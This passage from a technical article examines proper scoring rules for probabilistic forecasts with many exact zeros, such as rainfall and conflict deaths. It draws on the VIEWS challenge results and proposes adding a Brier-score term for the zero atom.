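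A Bayesian model often gives a known outcome distribution for each simulated set of parameters. Krüger and colleagues recommend averaging these distributions instead of drawing an outcome from each. In their simulation, 150 parameter draws approximated the forecast better under the CRPS than a smoothed density from 20,000 sampled outcomes. For rain, the averaged distribution would keep its atom at zero, and its probability of no rain would be the average of the individual distributions' probabilities.

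### The logarithmic score needs a density

A set of continuous draws has no density, so software has to estimate one before it can compute the logarithmic score. The usual method, kernel density estimation, replaces each draw with a narrow bell curve and averages the curves. The result depends on the curves' width, called the bandwidth.

Krüger and colleagues prove that, as a sample grows, its unadjusted CRPS approaches the score of the underlying distribution under weak conditions, including a finite mean. For the logarithmic score with an estimated density, their proof requires a bounded range, a continuous and strictly positive density, and further conditions that they call "stringent and difficult to check in practice". In 1,000 simulated repetitions, the quality of the approximation under the logarithmic score varied greatly, even for large samples. They also forecast US economic growth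 for 74 quarters, repeating the simulation with 16 random seeds. With small samples, the average score from an estimated density varied substantially between seeds.

These experiments used continuous distributions. Zeros make the problem worse because the forecast then has no density for the estimate to converge to. Krüger and colleagues use a bandwidth of about $1.06\,\hat\sigma\,m^{-1/5}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the draws. For the rainfall forecast, this bandwidth gives roughly the following results.

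| Draws | Bandwidth (mm) | Logarithmic score on a dry day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The score falls without limit as the sample grows, although the forecast never changes. The bell curves at zero also put half of the atom's probability, 0.3, on negative amounts of rain.

The R package's default bandwidth is zero, and so unusable, when more than about three quarters of the draws are zero. The bandwidth is proportional to the smaller of two measures of spread, one of which is the range of the middle half of the draws. With 20 draws from the rainfall forecast, the bandwidth is zero about 5% of the time.

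Treating zero separately avoids these failures. The share of zeros estimates the probability of no rain, and a density estimate covers only the positive amounts. But small samples often miss rare events. If the chance of rain is 1%, then 82% of 20-member ensembles have no wet member, and each of these would get an infinite penalty if it rained.

Another option is to fit a normal distribution to the ensemble and compute its logarithmic score, which meteorologists call the Ignorance score. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) found that without a correction this method favours ensembles with too much spread, whereas the unadjusted CRPS favours ensembles with too little. The paper's correction is exact only for normally distributed members, so it is not exact for rain with an atom at zero. The correction for the CRPS works for any distribution with a finite mean.

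### Use as a training loss

The same estimators can be training losses. Kelen and colleagues train neural networks to turn random noise into draws by minimising the fair CRPS, and engression does the same with the energy score. *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration* (Bretherton, Bon and colleagues, 2026) uses the unadjusted energy score to correct approximate Bayesian results. Yang and colleagues combine their closed form with the logarithmic score, which can make training unstable when used alone.

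The divisor matters most when training uses only a few draws per case. With two draws, minimising the unadjusted score in the rainfall example would produce a model that never predicts rain, while minimising the fair score would produce one that predicts the correct 40% chance.

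## How should mixed forecasts be evaluated in practice?

The VIEWS challenge of 2023/24 scored forecasts of monthly deaths in conflicts involving a state, a quantity that is nearly always zero. Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts for countries worldwide, grid cells in Africa and the Middle East, or both. They first forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to October of the previous year. They then forecast the 12 months from July 2024, submitting their forecasts before that period began.

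Hegre and colleagues made the CRPS the main score and added two secondary ones. The first is an interval score, which adds the width of the forecast's 90% interval to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If the forecast chance of any deaths is below 5%, the interval runs from 0 to 0, so forecasts of 1% and 4% get the same score.

The other is a logarithmic score. In its raw form it would often be infinite, because 1,000 samples cannot cover every possible death toll. The organisers therefore sorted the counts into 11 bins, with one for exactly 0, then 1–2, 3–5 and so on up to 1,001 or more, and added one imaginary sample to each bin. If $n_b$ of the 1,000 samples lie in the bin where the outcome falls, the penalty is

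$$-\log_2\frac{n_b+1}{1011},$$

which never exceeds 9.98.

Hegre and colleagues concede that this score is not proper for the death counts themselves, although without the imaginary samples it would be proper for the probabilities of the bins. With binning alone, a forecaster neither gains nor loses by moving probability from 300 deaths to 450, because both counts fall in the same bin. The imaginary samples, however, create a reason to misreport. They already give every bin a probability of about 0.001, so a forecaster does best to put nothing in a bin whose true probability is lower than that. If the chance of any deaths is 0.4%, spread evenly over the ten non-zero bins, the best submission is 1,000 zeros. Such cases are common at the grid level. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.4% of cells had any deaths in an average month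 of the training data.

The score also depends on the number of samples. With 12 samples instead of 1,000, even a perfect forecast has a penalty of $\log_2(23/13) = 0.82$. The organisers resampled short ensembles to 1,000 samples, which probably explains why a benchmark with 12 samples per cell scores only 0.08 to 0.10 in their table but about 0.86 in Mittermaier and colleagues' table.

### What the competition found

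Conflictology, the strongest of the organisers' country-level benchmarks, uses a country's last 12 monthly death tolls as the forecast for every month of the next year. The table shows some of the 20 entries and benchmarks that *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) compares over the six test years, with ranks in brackets.

| Country-level forecast | CRPS (deaths) | Binned logarithmic score | Interval score (deaths) |
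|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder | 44.86 (1) | 0.68 (6) | 807 (2) |
| Observed Markov model | 45.90 (2) | 0.58 (1) | 868 (6) |
| ConflictForecast | 47.54 (3) | 0.62 (2, tied) | 770 (1) |
| Zero-inflated model | 48.26 (5) | 1.71 (18) | 937 (9) |
| Conflictology | 49.36 (7) | 0.65 (4, tied) | 874 (7) |
| Always zero | 56.84 (13) | 1.59 (17) | 1,137 (13) |
| Negative binomial additive model | 9,460,460 (19) | 0.72 (8) | 186,598,021 (19) |

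Each score has a different winner. Only the Observed Markov model and ConflictForecast beat all four benchmarks on all three scores.

The zero-inflated and negative binomial models change rank the most between the CRPS and the logarithmic score. For the zero-inflated model, the organisers received only point predictions for the test years, which they turned into very narrow Poisson distributions. The CRPS penalises a narrow forecast only lightly if it is close to the outcome, whereas the logarithmic score can penalise it heavily. The negative binomial model's forecasts are too wide. Its average CRPS is over nine million deaths per country and month, which implies that some of its samples are absurdly large. The model still ranks eighth on the logarithmic score, which doesn't depend on how far those samples are from the outcome.

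Rankings also changed with the period. Conflictology had the best CRPS of the four benchmarks over the six years, but in 2022 its score of 124.00 was worse than the 120.97 for forecasting zero deaths everywhere. In February 2025, PRIO, the Oslo institute that launched the challenge, reported that Conflictology led at both the country and the grid level for the months after July 2024. A Bayesian negative binomial model was close behind it among the country forecasts, although that model's CRPS in the test years had been 132, more than twice that of always forecasting zero.

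At the grid level, forecasting zero everywhere is hard to beat. Its average CRPS over the six years was 0.45 deaths, which was the same to two decimals as that of the benchmark that pools a cell's recent history with its neighbours'. Mittermaier and colleagues' main model beat the all-zero forecast every year, but by only 0.009 to 0.015.

### Making an exact zero count

The CRPS and the energy score barely notice when a narrow peak replaces an atom. If exact zeros matter, we can add a term for them. Let $p$ be the forecast probability of zero, and let $v$ be 1 if the outcome is zero and 0 otherwise. For some $\lambda > 0$, the new score is

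$$S_\lambda(P,y) = \mathrm{ES}_\beta(P,y) + \lambda\,(p-v)^2.$$

The added term is $\lambda$ times the Brier score for the event "exactly zero".

The sum is still a kernel score, with

$$h_\lambda(x,x') = \|x-x'\|^\beta + \lambda\,(z-z')^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if $x$ is zero and 0 otherwise, and $z'$ does the same for $x'$. For a yes-or-no outcome such as $z$, the energy score equals the Brier score, so the second part of $h_\lambda$ produces the added term.

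The new function is conditionally negative definite, as a proper kernel score requires. For weights $a_i$ that add up to zero,

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j (z_i-z_j)^2 = -2\Big(\sum_i a_i z_i\Big)^2 \le 0,$$

and adding this to the same sum for $\|x-x'\|^\beta$ cannot make the total positive. The score is also strictly proper. If the true probability of zero is $q$, the score divergence is

$$d_\lambda(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D^2_\beta(P,Q) + \lambda\,(p-q)^2.$$

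Neither term is negative, and the first is zero only when $P = Q$.

In the Hilbert-space picture, the extra term moves the vector for zero away from all the others, in a separate direction. For $\beta = 1$, a dry day and a day with 0.1 mm of rain were 0.1 mm apart and are now $0.1 + \lambda$ apart. The table shows the average loss in millimetres for three errors in the rainfall forecast.

| $\lambda$ (mm) | Dry probability 0.4 instead of 0.6 | Atom spread over 0 to 0.1 mm | Wet-day mean 10 mm instead of 5 mm |
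|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3.61 | 0.13 |

With $\lambda = 1$ mm, ruling out dry days is already the worst of the three errors. This penalty is too harsh if the gauge records light drizzle as zero. The event should then be "recorded as zero", and the same proof holds with $p$ as the forecast probability of any amount below the detection limit.

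### What λ should be

The value of $\lambda$ sets how much an error in the probability of zero counts relative to an error in the amount. Suppose a builder can pay $c$ to cover a site, and will lose $L$ if it rains on the site uncovered. Covering it is worthwhile if the chance of rain exceeds $c/L$. Covering the site on a dry day wastes $c$, and leaving it uncovered on a wet day wastes $L - c$. If all values of $c$ between 0 and $L$ are equally likely, the average waste is $L/2$ times the Brier score. So $\lambda$ should be $L/2$, with $L$ converted into millimetres of forecast error. If an uncovered wet day is as bad as 5 mm of error, $\lambda$ is 2.5 mm, and an error in the dry probability counts twice as much as before.

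For deaths in conflict, $\lambda$ is a number of deaths, and choosing it is a political judgement. According to Mittermaier and colleagues' figures, about 0.8% of cell-months in 2018 had any deaths, and the all-zero forecast had an average CRPS of 0.144. The added term would have equalled the CRPS at $\lambda \approx 18$ deaths, the average toll in a cell-month with any deaths. In 2022, $\lambda$ would have had to be over 100 for the two terms to be equal. An evaluator who tuned $\lambda$ after the fact to balance them would therefore penalize the same missed outbreak very differently from year to year.

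### Outcomes with a category and an amount

Some outcomes have several categories, each with its own amounts. A day may be dry, rainy or snowy, for instance, with an amount of water if it is not dry. Adding separate scores for the category and the amount does not give a strictly proper score. Suppose rain and snow are equally likely, rain always brings 10 mm and snow always brings 2 mm. A forecaster who swaps the two amounts still has the right probabilities for the categories and the right overall distribution of amounts, and so gets the same average score as one who forecasts the true amounts.

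The remedy is to give each category its own axis. Rain of 10 mm becomes the point (10, 0), snow of 2 mm becomes (0, 2), and a dry day is (0, 0). The score is the energy score of these points plus

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k (p_k-v_k)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the forecast probability of category $k$ and $v_k$ is 1 if that category occurs and 0 otherwise. With two categories this is the earlier $\lambda(p-v)^2$. The forecaster who swaps the amounts now loses 3.14 mm on average for $\beta = 1$, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

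The combined score is strictly proper. The energy score is lowest only for the right distribution of points, which determines the probability of every non-zero amount in every category. Two categories, such as "dry" and "trace of snow, not measurable", can share the point at the origin, and the category term then determines how the probability there is divided between them.

If the categories have different units, the evaluator must divide each axis by a constant fixed in advance. The scheme works badly when one category is "never", because "never" would sit at the origin, next to the earliest dates. A fixed horizon or a bounded kernel works better in that case.

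### Averaging over many questions

The energy score with $\beta = 1$ has the same units as the outcome, so questions with widely spread outcomes dominate an average score. In the VIEWS test years, nine of the all-zero benchmark's ten highest CRPS values came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. Across the six years, Mittermaier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99998 between their model's average grid-level CRPS and the total number of deaths.

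If a death counts equally wherever it occurs, errors about large wars should weigh more in the average score. But the average then contains little information about forecasts for small conflicts, and an average over questions measured in millimetres, deaths and dollars is meaningless. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) cites Bolin and Wallin's argument that scale dependence can lead to wrong conclusions when forecasts come from different places, as in studies of extreme rainfall.

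Dividing by a constant from past data also works here, while other methods change the score. The next table compares the methods at two gauges where wet days average 5 and 50 mm. At both gauges, a forecaster reports a 0.4 chance of a dry day when the true chance is 0.6.

| Score | Loss, mean 5 mm | Loss, mean 50 mm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| CRPS with one-tenth weight above 20 mm | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
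| CRPS of $\log(1+y)$ | 0.042 | 0.112 | 2.7 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.041 | 0.041 | 1 |

The second row puts a weight inside the CRPS integral, as the bounded time scale did. This is called threshold weighting, and the score remains strictly proper as long as the weight is positive everywhere outcomes can fall. For example, scoring $\log(1+y)$ instead of $y$ gives threshold $x$ the weight $1/(1+x)$. The extra term for exact zeros is also a form of threshold weighting. For amounts that cannot be negative, it is the CRPS integrand at threshold 0, with a weight of $\lambda$ at that single point.

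Epidemic forecasters have particular reason to use logarithms because epidemics grow by multiplication. Forecasting 200 cases when 100 occur reflects about the same error in the growth rate as forecasting 2,000 when 1,000 occur, and on the logarithmic scale both errors are about 0.69. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) study such transformations in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) applies the CRPS to the logarithm of incidence, partly because models often produce extreme outliers during exponential growth.

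An earlier VIEWS competition also used $\log(1+y)$, but the organisers dropped it. Hegre and colleagues object that adding 1 is arbitrary, and that the choice matters when most outcomes are zero. They also expect the original scale to reward models that predict values above zero. Rainfall illustrates the first objection. In millimetres, the step from 0 to 0.1 mm has length 0.10 on the transformed scale, and the step from 5 to 10 mm has length 0.61. If the gauge reports in hundredths of a millimetre, the lengths are 2.40 and 0.69, so the difference between no rain and drizzle counts for more than the difference between a wet day and a very wet one. With $\log(1+y/c)$, the evaluator has to choose the constant $c$ explicitly.

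The scaled CRPS comes from Bolin and Wallin's *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019). They call a score locally scale invariant if the loss from a small error in the forecast does not depend on the scale of the outcome. Written as a penalty, their score is

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(P,y) = \frac{E|X-y|}{E|X-X'|} + \tfrac12\log E|X-X'|.$$

It divides by the forecast's own spread, which would normally invite forecasters to exaggerate that spread, but the logarithm charges them for doing so. To see that the charge is right, write $D_P$ and $D_Q$ for the expected distance between two draws from the forecast and from the truth. The squared energy distance is never negative, so $E|X-Y|$ is at least $(D_P+D_Q)/2$, and the expected penalty is at least

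$$\tfrac12 + \frac{D_Q}{2D_P} + \tfrac12\log D_P.$$

This is smallest at $D_P = D_Q$, where it equals $1 + \tfrac12\log D_Q$, the honest forecaster's expected penalty.

For forecasts that are nearly all zero, however, the scaled CRPS is a poor choice. A forecast that is certain of zero has no spread, so the formula divides by zero. Many VIEWS forecasts consisted of 1,000 zeros and would therefore have no score. Nearly certain forecasts have finite penalties, but these can be so large that a single wet day could decide the whole comparison. Suppose 5 mm falls in a desert where wet days average 5 mm. A forecaster who gave rain a 1% chance has a penalty of 49, and one who gave it a 0.1% chance has a penalty of 498.

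### Ratios and ranks that reward dishonesty

A proper score stays proper when divided by a constant fixed in advance, but generally not when divided by something that depends on the outcome. Multiplying a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ has the same effect on the forecaster as changing the probabilities of the outcomes, so the best report becomes the distribution proportional to $w(y)$ times the true one. For example, if an evaluator divides each day's score by $1+y$, with rain in millimetres, to obtain a kind of relative error, wet days count for less. The forecaster in the rainfall example then does best to report an 83% chance of a dry day instead of 60%.

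Leaving out cases because of their outcome is an extreme form of weighting by outcome, with every weight either 0 or 1. Scoring only wet days, for example, rewards a forecaster who always predicts rain. Mittermaier and colleagues come close to this when they rank forecasts by country. Their main model comes fifth of six over all countries, with an average CRPS rank of 3.70, but first over countries and years with at least one death, with an average rank of 2.43. They are right that these cases matter most to users, but a team that knew of the restriction beforehand could gain by exaggerating the risk everywhere. Selecting countries by the previous year's violence would avoid this problem.

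The ranking over all countries also penalizes honest forecasts. In 32 of the 80 countries nobody died in any test year, so benchmarks that submitted only zeros tied for first place there, and a model that left a tiny chance of violence came last. Ranks also discard the size of each difference in score. In the rainfall example, a forecaster who is certain of a dry day has a better average rank than one who forecasts the true distribution (1.36 against 1.64), despite a worse average score.

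Skill scores have a related problem. A skill score compares a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast, usually as 1 minus the ratio of the two. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes a version that divides the CRPS by a benchmark's mean absolute error, which removes the units. However, the reference forecast's score also depends on the outcome. Suppose an evaluator divides each day's Brier score by that of a reference that always gives rain a 40% chance, and then averages the ratios. The denominator is 0.16 on dry days and 0.36 on wet ones, so errors on dry days count for more. If the true chance of rain is 40%, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 23%.

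Averaging both scores over all questions and then dividing once does much less harm. Forecasters who answered the same questions share one denominator, so the skill score ranks them in the same order as the average score. A forecaster who wants the highest expected skill score still has a slight incentive to misreport, but it shrinks as the number of questions grows. The ratio is undefined if the reference forecast was exactly right on every question, as happens with an all-zero benchmark in a peaceful country.

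### A procedure

1. Fix the set of possible outcomes and their units before anyone submits a forecast. Decide what counts as zero when the instrument has a detection limit, and how to record events that may never happen.
2. Choose $\beta$, $\lambda$ and any weights from the costs of errors or from past data, and publish them. Fix the number of samples and the estimator as well.
3. Score all forecasters on the same questions and rank them by average score. Choose any subgroups using only information available before the outcomes.
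4. Report the Brier score for the atom separately, even if the main score already includes it. Otherwise a good forecast of amounts can hide a bad forecast of zeros.
5. Test whether the differences in average score could be due to chance.

The Diebold–Mariano test suits this purpose, but its standard error must allow for dependence. Months of the same war are not independent, and neither are neighbouring grid cells, so the 157,320 cell-months in a VIEWS test year contain much less information than the same number of independent observations would.

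Mittermaier and colleagues argue from a simulation that their lead is real. In it, wrongly placing a tenth of the forecasts of violence raised the CRPS by 0.018 to 0.027, while their best models led the best benchmark by 0.007 on average. This comparison helps to judge how much better the forecasts are, but not whether the lead could be luck. A rough test for luck is to treat each year as one observation. Over the six test years, their main model beat the all-zero forecast by an average of 0.0128. That is only 3% of the all-zero forecast's score, but the lead varied so little that it is about 12 times its standard error. Against the benchmark that includes neighbouring cells, the average lead was almost as large, 0.0117, but it ranged from 0.003 to 0.035. It is 2.3 times its standard error, below the roughly 2.6 needed for significance at the 5% level with six years.
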